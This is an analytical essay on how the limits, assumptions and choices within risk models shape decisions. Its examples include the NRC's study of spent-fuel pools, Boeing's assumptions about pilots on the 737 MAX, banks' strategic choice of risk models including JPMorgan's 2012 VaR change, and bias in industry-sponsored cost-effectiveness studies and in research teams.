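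Removing the 50-mile limit raised the estimated benefit of the transfer more than using the highest earthquake estimates NRC staff tried. For pools of the Fukushima type, the staff estimated that the transfer would avoid 1,740 person-rem per pool within 50 miles, after weighting by probability. (Person-rem is the total dose to everyone exposed.) The figure rose to 9,510 with the highest earthquake estimates, and to 11,120 with the original earthquake estimates and no distance limit. Removing the limit also had the larger effect for the other three types of pool.

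Varying enough of the staff's inputs together could still change the conclusion. In a "high" case that combined several pessimistic inputs, the benefits for the Fukushima-type pools came to $73 million, well above the cost. The staff considered that case too conservative to act on.

In later work, the outside critics changed more of the assumptions. In *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool*, von Hippel and Schoeppner (2017) estimated the losses avoided at about $2 trillion per fire. They counted losses beyond 50 miles, used the contamination threshold for relocation applied after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and assumed that decontamination would take at least four years. The NRC staff had assumed that nearly everyone could go home within one year. At the staff's own probability of a fire, $2 trillion per fire comes to about $200 million per pool before discounting,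 four times the cost of the casks.

In *UCS in Science*, Lyman (2017) compares the $2 trillion with an NRC damage estimate of $125 billion. Lyman, who wrote an article in *Science* with the two physicists, also cites their finding that a fire at Peach Bottom could force nearly 20 million people to relocate in average weather. The staff's average across all the pools was about 3.5 million. Part of that gap comes from the choice of plant, since more people live near Peach Bottom than near most plants.

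None of the critics was neutral. Lyman directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Von Hippel had criticised the NRC's risk studies since the 1970s and also sat on the National Academies committee, so the committee's review isn't fully independent of his criticism. But the case against the distance limit relies mostly on the NRC staff's own figures.

### Leaving out sabotage and displacement

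The NRC staff considered eight kinds of initiating event, including earthquakes, dropped casks and accidental aircraft impacts, but no deliberate attack. They explained that the NRC's existing security rules dealt with sabotage. The National Academies committee asked for a technical analysis to support this and did not get one. It also found the reasoning inconsistent, because the staff allowed for the possibility that the emergency equipment required by NRC rules for refilling a damaged pool would fail, but not that the security rules would fail. Von Hippel and Schoeppner remark that the staff could just as well have declared that existing rules dealt with safety and set the chance of any fire to zero.

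William Magwood, one of the NRC's five commissioners, replied that the fuel would behave in much the same way however the leak began. That is a fair answer about the consequences of an attack, although an attack, unlike an earthquake, could be timed for the weeks when the fuel is hottest. But it doesn't address how often leaks would happen, and leaving out a cause lowers the estimated frequency.

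Nobody has a reliable frequency for attacks on fuel pools, but an analyst can calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. In the base case, sabotage would have to make fires more than seven times as likely before the benefits matched the costs. With harm counted at any distance and each rem valued at $4,000, it would only have to make them about a quarter more likely, or one extra fire per pool in roughly 800,000 years. It would be very hard to show that the risk of attack is lower than that. Each limit on the analysis therefore appears to matter less when the others are also applied.

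The staff relied less on the cost-benefit analysis than on an earlier comparison of the risk with the NRC's safety goals, which cover early deaths within a mile of a plant and cancer deaths within ten miles. They put the cancer risk at under 1% of the permitted level, and the risk of early death at zero because they assumed that people would leave in time. Neither goal counts displacement. A fire that emptied an area larger than New Jersey would therefore add very little to the risk as measured by these goals, and a more effective evacuation would make the plant appear safer.

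Von Hippel and Schoeppner calculated how often a plant could have a large release and still meet the cancer goal. The staff estimated that such a release would give people living near the plant a 4.4 in 10,000 chance of dying of cancer. The goal allows a chance of 2 in a million a year, so a plant could have a large release every 220 years. With 61 plants, the country could have one about every four years.

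This limit on the type of harm formally settled the question. The staff wrote that even where the benefits exceeded the costs, the gain measured against the safety goals was too small to justify the expense. Magwood agreed that the comparison with the goals was enough to support the decision, but conceded that a pool fire could spread further than the reactor accidents the method was designed for. The Commission voted 4 to 1 in 2014 to close the matter. Chairman Macfarlane, who dissented, pointed out in *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030* that the benefits of the transfer would cover its costs at some plants once the staff counted distant harm and updated the value of a rem.

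The staff defended the analysis by saying they had tilted it towards the transfer in other ways. NRC's *Spent Fuel Pool Safety and Consideration of Expedited Transfer* (2014) lists pessimistic assumptions about how often accidents begin, how easily the pool liner tears, whether air can cool the fuel, whether emergency measures work and how much material escapes. NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safeguards endorsed the conclusion and found that crowded pools met the safety goals by orders of magnitude. The pessimistic assumptions raised the calculated benefit. But the National Academies committee observed that mixing assumptions in this way makes it hard to put a confidence range on the result, so nobody can say whether the pessimistic ones make up for the harm left out.

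The evidence on motive is mixed. Von Hippel and Schoeppner suspect that political pressure skewed the analysis. They cite Senator Pete Domenici, who wrote that in 1998 he had threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third because it was regulating too aggressively. In 2012 the NRC staff recommended filtered vents for Fukushima-type reactors, even though the measurable benefits alone did not justify the cost. The industry's lobbying organisation objected furiously, and the commissioners rejected the proposal 3 to 2. A year later, the staff relied on the base case in their analysis of spent fuel. They may have learned to keep to the formal rules, or they may have thought the argument for the vents was stronger. In the staff's favour, NRC guidance prescribed the method, and they calculated and published the results that critics later used against them.

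### The assumed pilot response on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in 2017, had new engines and a new flight control function called MCAS. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS repeatedly.

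In its safety assessment, Boeing considered MCAS activating when it shouldn't, but assumed that the pilots would deal with the problem. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators identified four assumptions about crews that Boeing used for the MAX and other models (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). One, taken from FAA guidance, was that a pilot who feels high forces on the controls will act immediately to relieve them. The guidance allowed pilots a few seconds to recognise a problem and respond. The panel found that the crews in the two accidents had not behaved as this assumption predicted.

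The rest of the assessment depended on the assumption that pilots would correct the aircraft within seconds. Aviation engineers classify each failure by how bad its effects would be, and the category sets how rare the failure must be and how closely they must study it. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one up to once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one up to once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. An unwanted MCAS activation adds to the pilots' workload if they correct the aircraft in time, but may cause a crash if they don't. On the assumption that they would, Boeing classed it as major in normal flight, which allowed it to occur up to 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic failure.

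The "major" classification also determined which analyses Boeing had to carry out. According to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators (2019), it did not require a fault tree or a detailed study of how each component could fail, which the rules reserved for the two more severe categories. It also allowed a system to depend on a single sensor. The MAX carried two sensors that measured the angle of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. The Indonesian report found that Boeing had judged a single sensor acceptable because of mistaken assumptions about how crews would respond. The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor first among the safety issues it had to resolve on the aircraft.

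A fault tree for "MCAS activates wrongly" would have shown that one bad sensor was enough, and would have prompted the analysts to ask what else a bad sensor does. In the accidents, the bad sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault behind it. The test pilots therefore faced one clear problem, without the several false alarms that made it harder for the crews who crashed to identify.

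Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but after the early assessments it extended the system to low speeds and made it much more powerful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not consistently update its hazard assessment to reflect these changes. During certification, the description of MCAS was also removed from the draft crew operating manual. The assessment therefore relied on pilots to handle a malfunction in a system that many of them had never heard of.

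A legal limit on scope made these gaps harder to see. Because the MAX was a version of an existing aircraft, the FAA's rule for changed products required Boeing to reassess only the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA followed the rule, and that the rule worked well for assessing changes separately but poorly for assessing how they combine. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

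On commercial pressure, the panel reported signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. The US House transportation committee went much further in its 2020 final report, describing Boeing as racing to match a rival Airbus model and determined that pilots of earlier 737s should not need simulator training for the MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The committee also obtained notes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees discussed how presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They preferred to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

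Those notes are unusually direct evidence of motive, because they show people considering the regulatory consequences when choosing how to describe a system. The evidence about the pilot assumption is more mixed. The assumption came from official guidance, Boeing used it on other aircraft, and the Indonesian investigators accepted that it was consistent with industry practice. But the committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept the assumption and did not tell the FAA about the test. The assumption may have begun as an ordinary convention, but after the test Boeing had a reason to re-examine it and a financial interest in not changing it.

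### When safeguards share a cause

Independence between failures is probably the most common boundary condition assumed in risk models. It is seldom listed as an assumption, because the analyst makes it simply by multiplying two probabilities. For example, if two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, they will fail together 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose that one in ten of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables both. That shared cause disables both safeguards 1 time in 1,000. Coinciding separate failures add 0.009 × 0.009, or about 1 in 12,000. Together, these make both safeguards fail about 1 time in 925, which is eleven times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict.

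The error grows with each added safeguard that the shared cause can also disable. A third such safeguard, with the same failure rate, lowers the calculated risk to 1 in a million, but the true risk stays at about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher.

On the 737 MAX, the two safeguards against an unwanted dive were a working sensor and an alert pilot. The sensor fault that triggered MCAS also triggered false alarms, so the pilot was least likely to respond well when the sensor had failed. If pilots miss the problem 1 time in 100 in a quiet simulator but 1 time in 4 among alarms, an analyst who uses the first figure understates the danger by a factor of 25. Running more quiet simulator sessions would make that figure more precise but would not correct the error.

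The Peach Bottom spent-fuel study made similar assumptions. In the study, successful emergency measures made a release about 19 times less likely. When the staff estimated how often those measures would succeed, they assumed that equipment was available, enough people were on hand, and no reactor was melting down nearby and blocking access to the pool. The National Academies committee noted that these conditions might not hold if an earthquake damaged several reactors and pools at once, as happened at Fukushima. In the later analysis of all 94 pools, the staff more cautiously based their release frequencies on emergency measures failing.

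The Peach Bottom study also set a time limit that assumed a dependable emergency response. According to von Hippel and Schoeppner, the staff ruled out fires from water slowly boiling away because the fuel would take more than 72 hours to become exposed, and they did not believe a plant could stay out of control for that long. At Fukushima, TEPCO could not directly measure the water level in the Unit 4 pool until a month after the earthquake. It had been adding water, but less was reaching the pool than the company thought. In von Hippel and Schoeppner's reconstruction, a fire could have started in early April without an unplanned leak that brought in more water from the neighbouring reactor well.

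### Good reasons for a limit and ways to test it

Every risk analysis needs limits, and often someone other than the analyst sets them. The NRC staff worked under guidance that prescribed the 50-mile radius and the value of a rem, and Boeing's engineers worked under a rule that exempted unchanged parts of the aircraft. A legal mandate is a good reason for an analyst to respect a limit, but it doesn't show that the limit suits the question. In both cases the rule was older than the technology or accident under study. The NRC wrote its safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident, which released little radioactive material, and at a time when hardly anyone had analysed fires in fuel pools.

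Poor data can also justify a limit. The NRC's dispersion model assumes that the weather everywhere is the same as at the plant, which is tolerable nearby but less accurate with distance. Sabotage is even harder to quantify, and even Macfarlane, who wanted the staff to consider it, accepted that analysts can't quantify security risks the way they quantify accidents. But if the staff leave out a harm because they can't measure it, they in effect estimate it as zero, which is usually a poor estimate. They could have reported it separately as a rough range or a description, as the National Academies committee suggested.

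A third reason for fixed limits is comparability. A regulator that uses the same radius and the same value of a rem in every analysis can rank its proposals and can't adjust the method to suit each one. AI developers make a related argument for counting only the risk that a model adds beyond that of existing tools. But a fixed limit makes options comparable only if it excludes a similar share of the harm from each, which the 50-mile circle did not do.

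The most direct test of a limit is to move it and see whether the decision changes. Analysts should move limits together as well as one at a time. Counting harm beyond 50 miles raised the benefits of moving spent fuel from 13% of the costs to about 56%, and neither the higher value of a rem nor the lower discount rate was enough alone to close the gap. With all three changes, the benefits exceed the costs, so a reader who saw only the separate results would wrongly conclude that the decision was robust. The NRC staff mostly varied one input at a time, and the National Academies committee criticised them for it.

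The equivalent test for an assumed condition is to suppose that it fails. On the 737 MAX, assuming that the pilot took ten seconds to react instead of three moved the failure from "major" to "catastrophic". The category therefore depended on the pilot's reaction time, which was the figure that most needed evidence. Anyone with the right documents can run such a test. The NRC published its alternative calculations, and outsiders used them to challenge the decision within three years. Boeing's analyses of MCAS were spread across so many documents that the international panel had difficulty judging whether the company had fully shown compliance, even with access to the files and after two crashes.

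## Choosing among defensible models

Often a risk model has no fault that a reviewer can point to, such as a missing flood or a badly chosen 50-mile circle. Several models of the same risk may all meet professional standards, and the rules may let the interested party choose among them. A bank can estimate its trading losses from one year of market prices or from four. A drug company can assume that a treatment's benefits end with the trial or last for life.

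A single choice among defensible models is almost no evidence of motive, because each option has reputable supporters. But when many parties choose from the same options, researchers can check whether their choices follow their interests. Three studies of one gas terminal at Oxnard could not show such a pattern.

### What a bank gains from an optimistic model

Banks lend mostly borrowed money. Regulators make them fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. Since the 1990s, international rules have let large banks use their own risk models to calculate some of the capital they need. A bank knows its business better than the supervisor does, so its model may well be more accurate. But the bank also needs less capital if its model produces a low estimate of risk.

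The economist Jean-Edouard Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019). An earlier draft (Colliard 2015) describes a bank that privately learns which of several risk models is correct, then tells the supervisor which one it uses. The more optimistic the reported model, the less capital the supervisor requires for each loan. A bank with $8 billion of capital can lend $100 billion if it must hold 8%, and $160 billion if it must hold 5%. If the loans do well, the bank keeps the extra profit, and if they do very badly, the deposit insurer pays for whatever the capital doesn't cover. Without further regulation, the bank's only reasons not to report a false model are that defending it takes time and that it may lead the bank itself into bad decisions.

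A supervisor can add a penalty for losses that were unlikely under the reported model. Suppose the chance of low losses is 95% under the optimistic model and 80% under the cautious one. A bank that opts out of using its own model expects to earn 100 if the optimistic model is true and 90 if the cautious one is. The supervisor lets any bank that reports the optimistic model keep about 105 if losses are low and nothing if they are high. A bank that reports it truthfully expects 0.95 × 105, or about 100. A bank that reports it knowing the cautious model is true expects 0.80 × 105, or 84, which is less than the 90 it would earn by being honest. The penalty stops working if the models are too similar. With chances of 95% and 93%, the false report earns about 98 on average, which is more than 90.

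Penalties also fail when the models agree about ordinary losses and differ only about rare, very large ones. This is common because there is much more data on ordinary losses than on catastrophic ones. A loss big enough to show that a bank's model was too optimistic also makes the bank fail, so it can't pay a penalty. Colliard's draft offers three remedies, none of them attractive. The government can rescue failed banks that had reported cautiously, demand so much capital that every bank survives long enough to be punished, or in effect pay banks for cautious reports.

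The published paper puts more weight on audits, which can catch a biased model before any loss occurs. Colliard finds that a supervisor can spend less on audits by making capital requirements respond less to the bank's model than they ideally would. Suppose a false report earns a bank $30 million and costs it $300 million if an audit finds it. The supervisor then has to audit at least one bank in ten to deter false reports. If a less responsive capital rule halves the gain, one in twenty is enough.

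The supervisor may also have its own interests. In Colliard's analysis, a national supervisor whose preferred capital ratios differ from those of an international authority will choose to tolerate biased models. This could happen when other countries would bear part of the damage from a bank's failure.

One popular remedy is a leverage ratio, a minimum capital requirement that ignores risk. Colliard argued in the 2015 draft that adding one could backfire. It would constrain the safest banks and make them lend less, which would raise interest rates and make it more profitable for riskier banks to understate their risk and lend more. The published abstract instead lists leverage ratios among the policy answers it discusses, along with greater use of backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with what happened.

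All this describes what banks would do if they chose their models strategically. It can't show that they do, but it gives a way to tell strategy from honest error. If the choice is strategic, tighter capital rules or stronger demand for loans should push more banks towards optimistic models, whereas neither should affect which model a bank picks if the models are wrong by mistake.

### Persuading people who already have the data

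Colliard's supervisor is at a disadvantage because the bank has private information. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) argue in *Using Models to Persuade* that publishing all the data would not remove the opportunity to persuade. In their framework, everyone sees the same data, and the persuader supplies only a way of interpreting it. The audience adopts that interpretation if it explains the data better than their existing one, and then uses it to update their beliefs correctly.

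Suppose a regulator thinks a plant is equally likely to be safe, with a near miss in 10% of years, or unsafe, with a near miss in 40% of years. The plant had a near miss in each of its first three years and none in the next five. If all eight years count equally, an unsafe plant would produce that record about 1 time in 200 (0.4³ × 0.6⁵) and a safe one about 1 time in 1,700 (0.1³ × 0.9⁵), so the regulator should conclude that the plant is probably unsafe.

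The owner now suggests that the first three years were a running-in period, when any plant has an even chance of a near miss each year. If so, only the five quiet years are informative. A campaign group suggests instead that the staff stopped reporting near misses after the third year, so only the three bad years count.

| Reading of the record | Probability of the record under this reading | Chance that the plant is unsafe |
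|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 0.3% | 89% |
| The early years were a running-in period | 4.2% | 12% |
| Staff stopped reporting after year three | 3.3% | 98% |
| Any plant would have had exactly this record | 100% | 50% |

The owner's reading fits the record about 15 times as well as the regulator's original one, and slightly better than the campaigners'. A regulator who chooses by fit will therefore adopt the owner's reading and lower the estimated chance that the plant is unsafe from 89% to 12%, even though nobody has disputed a near miss or changed either of the two rates.

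The last row shows the limit on this kind of persuasion. A reading that explains the record perfectly leaves the regulator at the initial 50%, because a record that was bound to happen can't distinguish safe plants from unsafe ones. Persuaders therefore have to trade fit against how far they can move the audience. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition between persuaders tends to neutralise the data, as each side looks for a story that fits better than the other's, so hearing both sides may not bring out the truth. They also find that the true model can lose badly when it happens to fit poorly, and they wrote in their 2019 working paper that a wrong model often wins in that case. A run of bad luck, for example, looks improbable under the correct model, so someone can offer a wrong model that explains it better.

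The theory assumes a fairly trusting audience, which judges an interpretation by how well it fits the data and doesn't discount it because an interested party designed it after seeing the record. A regulator who required the owner to define the running-in period before the plant opened would be much harder to persuade. The owner may also be right, since new plants do have early problems, and the eight years of data cannot settle whether this one did.

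### Which models banks choose

The main evidence that such choices follow interests comes from banks' trading. In *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) studied how large banks calculate value-at-risk, or VaR. A ten-day VaR of $150 million at the 99% level means the bank should lose more than $150 million in only one ten-day period in a hundred. According to a 2024 draft of the study, the researchers went through the public reports of 17 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019 and recorded three choices that regulators left to the banks.

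The first is the simulation method. Historical simulation applies the market moves of past days to the bank's current holdings and takes the VaR from the worst results. Monte Carlo simulation uses the past only to estimate how prices vary and move together. It then generates many random market days, including some with combinations of price moves that have never occurred.

The banks also chose how to estimate losses over a holding period of ten trading days. They could model ten-day losses directly, or calculate a one-day figure and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. Finally, they chose how much historical data to use, with a minimum of one year. With a one-year window, a market crash drops out of the calculation after a year, much as screening removes a flood from a reactor study.

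The researchers compared reported VaR across these options, allowing for each bank's size and profits and for market volatility. Their strictest comparisons also removed fixed differences between banks and changes that affected all banks in the same quarter. Few banks changed their data window, so the researchers could not make the strictest comparison for that choice.

| Option | Reported VaR, looser comparisons | Reported VaR, strictest comparison | Days when losses exceeded VaR |
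|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo instead of other methods | 19–30% higher | 10% higher | 55% fewer |
| One-day figure scaled up instead of direct ten-day figure | 56% higher | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| More than one year of data | 52–56% higher | not available | 38–45% more |

The study's VaR percentages come from reading coefficients on a logarithmic scale directly as percentages, which understates the larger ones. A coefficient of 0.52 corresponds to a VaR about 68% higher, not 52%.

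A lower VaR directly reduces the capital a bank must hold. Regulators set the requirement by multiplying VaR by at least three, and they penalize a bank whose losses exceed its VaR on five or more days in a year by raising the multiplier to as much as four. A bank that understates its VaR by more than a quarter needs less capital even at the maximum penalty than it would if it reported accurately and had no penalty (0.75 × 4 = 3), unless the supervisor makes it change its model. Penalties were also rare. The average bank had 0.35 days of excess losses a quarter, well below the 1.25 that would trigger one, and the choice of method or holding period had no clear effect on the chance of a penalty.

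A bank that is short of capital gains more from a low estimate, and the draft finds that such banks were less likely to choose each of the three options that go with a higher VaR. Mariathasan and colleagues summarise the difference as 30%, but this is an average effect of the logarithm of a bank's capital ratio, not a gap between two groups of banks. It means that a bank with half the capital ratio of another was about 20 percentage points less likely to choose the higher-VaR option.

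Colliard's theory predicts this for strategic banks, and honest error would not produce it. The link between low capital and the choice of model was also weaker in countries with more supervisors per bank. This was true for the simulation method and the data window, but not for the holding period.

The study separates the effect of model structure from that of input numbers better than any single accident does, since all three choices concern how a bank builds its model. The separation is incomplete because the researchers could not run two methods on the same holdings, and they controlled for a bank's size and profit but not for what it traded. A bank might adopt Monte Carlo because it had begun to trade more options, which Monte Carlo handles better than historical simulation does. Its VaR would then rise with the new risk whichever method it used.

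The difficulty is clearest in the choice of data window. Banks that used more history reported higher VaRs but still had more days of excess losses. If a longer window were only a more cautious way to measure the same holdings, those days should have been rarer. Perhaps these banks took more risk. The draft attributes the excess losses mainly to the financial crisis, when older, calmer data made a model slow to react, and the excess losses shrink when the researchers leave out 2008 and 2009.

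The holding-period result is weaker still. The researchers counted a bank as using the one-day method if it published only a one-day VaR, and they multiplied that figure by 3.16 to compare it with the others. This classification reflects what banks disclosed as much as how they modelled risk. From 2013, American regulators also required their banks, about a third of the sample, to calculate a ten-day figure, so those banks could no longer choose whether to do so.

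The research team has also changed its mind about which options are conservative. *Risk Modelling*, a 2019 conference abstract by Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, describes longer data windows and scaled-up one-day figures as ways for distressed banks to report lower or less accurate VaRs. The 2024 draft treats both as conservative, though its introduction reverses the holding-period result shown in its table. There is no firm theoretical answer, because scaling up a one-day figure can understate losses in turbulent markets but may overstate them for banks that trade in and out quickly. A researcher who calls an option conservative because it produced higher figures has some of the same freedom that banks have in choosing a model.

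That leaves the simulation method as the best of the three tests. But ten of the 17 banks never switched to or from Monte Carlo, so the hundreds of quarterly observations contain far fewer separate decisions. Banks also have innocent reasons to use historical simulation, which is simpler, easier to explain and free of assumptions about the distribution of losses. It is also the norm, used by 72% of the 54 banks that the European Banking Authority surveyed in 2020, according to Risk.net's *Most EU banks use historical simulation approach to VAR*.

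In the 2026 version of the study, Merrouche and colleagues find that banks using the softer, simpler method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk to the regulator. This counts against one innocent explanation, that banks use the method because their holdings are safer and don't need anything more elaborate. Convenience could still explain why a bank picks it, but not why banks with little capital pick it more often.

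Some evidence suggests that the banks did not simply understate their risk. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% model's estimate on about 0.63 days a quarter. The banks averaged 0.1 such days from 2002 to 2006 and about 0.2 from 2011 to 2019, so their models overstated risk in ordinary times, when the error mattered little. Between 2007 and 2010 the average was 1.1, so the models understated risk in the crisis. This pattern could reflect strategy, but it would also result from calibrating any model on calm years.

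*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) looked at what the same 17 banks did after their models had failed. Banks that had underestimated their losses more often in the past year were less likely to report a switch to a stricter model. Honest modellers should be more likely to switch after such failures, unless they attribute them to bad luck. Of the 252 model changes found in the banks' reports, about 60% lowered capital requirements. Supervisors had approved all of those, and outsiders cannot see which changes the banks requested but did not get.

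Research on ordinary loans gives a cleaner comparison, because several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates than other banks did for the same loan, a gap that the borrower's riskiness can't explain. But each bank's estimate depends on both the structure of its model and the inputs, so the comparison is better evidence that banks had a motive to report lower risk than that they did so through model structure.

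### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained emails in which JPMorgan Chase decided to change a model, the kind of decision that the statistics can't show. It published its report in March 2013. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, had built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default or look more likely to. The portfolio eventually lost more than $6 billion, and the press called the trader behind it the London Whale.

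The office's VaR, which here meant the loss it expected to exceed on one trading day in 20, went over its $95 million limit in mid-January 2012 and helped push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. The bank temporarily raised both limits. Meanwhile, staff were preparing a new VaR model, and an internal message included an estimate that it would lower the office's VaR by 44%.

| | Old model, January 27 | New model, January 30 |
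|---|---|---|
| VaR of the Chief Investment Office | $132 million | $66 million |
| Position against the $95 million limit | $37 million over | $29 million under |

Only a weekend separated January 27 from January 30, and the traders had not halved their positions in that time, so nearly all of the drop came from the model. The traders then had room to add to their positions, and the face value of the portfolio roughly tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million.

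This before-and-after comparison holds the portfolio almost constant, which the 17-bank study could not do. It still overstates the effect of a legitimate choice between models, because some of the drop in VaR came from an arithmetic error that an ordinary check could have caught. The bank's internal investigation found that a spreadsheet in the new model divided by the sum of two rates when its designer had meant to divide by their average. This probably halved the volatility in part of the calculation.

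The evidence of motive is unusually good. Common Dreams (2013) reprints the subcommittee's finding that the bank "hurriedly adopted" the model while the office was in breach of its limits. The same passage says that traders, risk staff and analysts frequently attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower them. When another of the bank's models showed in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, one of the office's risk managers called the result garbage. The staff challenged high figures but accepted a low one that contained a spreadsheet error.

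There was still an honest case for replacing the old model. Work on the new one had begun in 2011, before the breach, partly to meet new international rules, and the analysts had concluded, perhaps sincerely, that the old model overstated the risk. But the breach made the replacement more urgent, which made it less likely that anyone would test the new model properly before relying on it.

The bank was still willing to revise its models after the episode. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report, the bank revoked the faulty model in May 2012 and revised its approach again four months later, which cut the whole bank's VaR by 20%.

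### Who pays for cost-effectiveness studies

Health economists have a much larger sample to work with. Public health systems and insurers often consult a cost-effectiveness study when deciding whether to pay for a new treatment. These studies divide the treatment's extra cost by the extra health it brings, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The payer compares the result with a threshold, such as $50,000 or $100,000 per QALY.

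A model's structure can determine whether a treatment meets the cost-effectiveness threshold. Suppose a drug costs $60,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.1 QALYs a year. If the analyst counts only the three years of the clinical trial, the drug costs $200,000 per QALY. If the analyst assumes the benefit continues for twelve years, it costs $50,000. Nobody has observed years four to twelve, but leaving them out would understate the benefit if it lasts. The opinion article *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2022) objects to the whole practice because the accepted standards rest on lifetime simulations driven by assumptions.

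Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, took all 8,192 eligible studies published between 1976 and 2021 from a registry at Tufts University. Industry had sponsored 2,437 of them, or about 30%. The sponsored studies were more likely than the others to report results below each of three common cost-effectiveness thresholds.

| Threshold per QALY | Odds of coming in under it, sponsored relative to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
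|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.06 | 1.82 to 2.33 |
| $100,000 | 2.95 | 2.52 to 3.44 |
| $150,000 | 3.34 | 2.80 to 3.99 |

Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will overestimate the gap. If half of the other studies had ratios under $100,000, odds 2.95 times as high would mean about 75% of the sponsored ones did. Xie and Zhou also compared the ratios themselves in the 5,877 studies where the treatment cost more and improved health. The ratios were 33% lower in sponsored studies, a difference that would bring a treatment from $70,000 per QALY to $47,000.

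With this many studies, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the pattern held across diseases and types of study. But the comparison does not separate the effect of model structure from that of input numbers. A sponsored study may reach a lower ratio through a longer time horizon or a weaker rival treatment, but also through inputs such as a more favourable trial result or a lower price.

It doesn't isolate motivated modelling either. Companies know much about their products before they commission a study, and have good reason to pay for one when the product is good value. They can also decline to publish an unfavourable result. Either practice would make low ratios common among published sponsored studies, even if every analyst modelled impartially. A fairer test would compare sponsored and independent studies of the same drug, for the same patients, against the same alternative. Withholding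 unfavourable results would still let interested parties shape the published evidence, but by choosing among finished studies rather than among models.

The distinction may not matter much to a payer who has to set a price. Xie and Zhou recommend analyses by independent bodies, especially for countries that rely on published analyses and can't afford to do their own.

### Researchers with the same data and different views

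Ideally, a test of whether people's preferences shape the structure of their models would give many analysts the same data and the same question. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed a social science experiment that came close to this, involving 158 researchers in 71 teams. The organisers first asked the researchers for their views on immigration policy, then gave every team the same data and asked whether immigration affects public support for social programmes.

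In the working paper *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, Borjas and Breznau report that teams of researchers who favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for social programmes, while teams who opposed it tended to find that it lowered support. The teams could choose which part of the data to use, how to define the main variables and which statistical model to fit, according to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute. They produced 1,253 models, with estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

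Of the studies here, this one best separates the effect of model structure from that of the input data. Every team had the same data, so any differences between their results had to come from how the teams analyzed the data. The teams also couldn't choose an easier question or a more promising dataset, as a drug company can.

The researchers who first ran the experiment had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same results, finding that a team's opinions made no difference once they accounted for its methods. Borjas and a co-author explain in City Journal why accounting for methods could hide the effect of opinion. If every pro-immigration team picks method A, which gives a positive estimate, and every anti-immigration team picks method B, which gives a negative one, opinion makes no difference among teams using the same method, even though it determined every result. An auditor who checks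 only whether a bank has applied its chosen model correctly likewise overlooks how the bank's interests may have shaped its choice of model.

The participants also rated one another's work, including whether the analytical decisions were defensible, according to Heterodox Academy, an association of academics. Teams with strong views on either side got lower scores, and their lower-rated models helped to produce the estimates at the two extremes. This suggests that expert reviewers can detect some of the slant, and that the experiment was not purely a choice among equally good models. Poor skill alone could explain extreme results, but it should scatter them in both directions regardless of each team's opinions.

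A more innocent explanation is also possible. People's views on immigration depend partly on what they believe about its effects. A researcher who expects immigration to weaken support for welfare may take a positive estimate as a sign of an error, look for the error and change the model. Checking surprising results is good practice, but if researchers check only those results, their estimates will drift towards what they expected, even if nobody wants a particular answer. The experiment recorded opinions about policy, so it can't distinguish what researchers wanted to find from what they expected to find. The teams also had no money at stake, and a bank's or a drug company's financial incentive might have a stronger or different effect.

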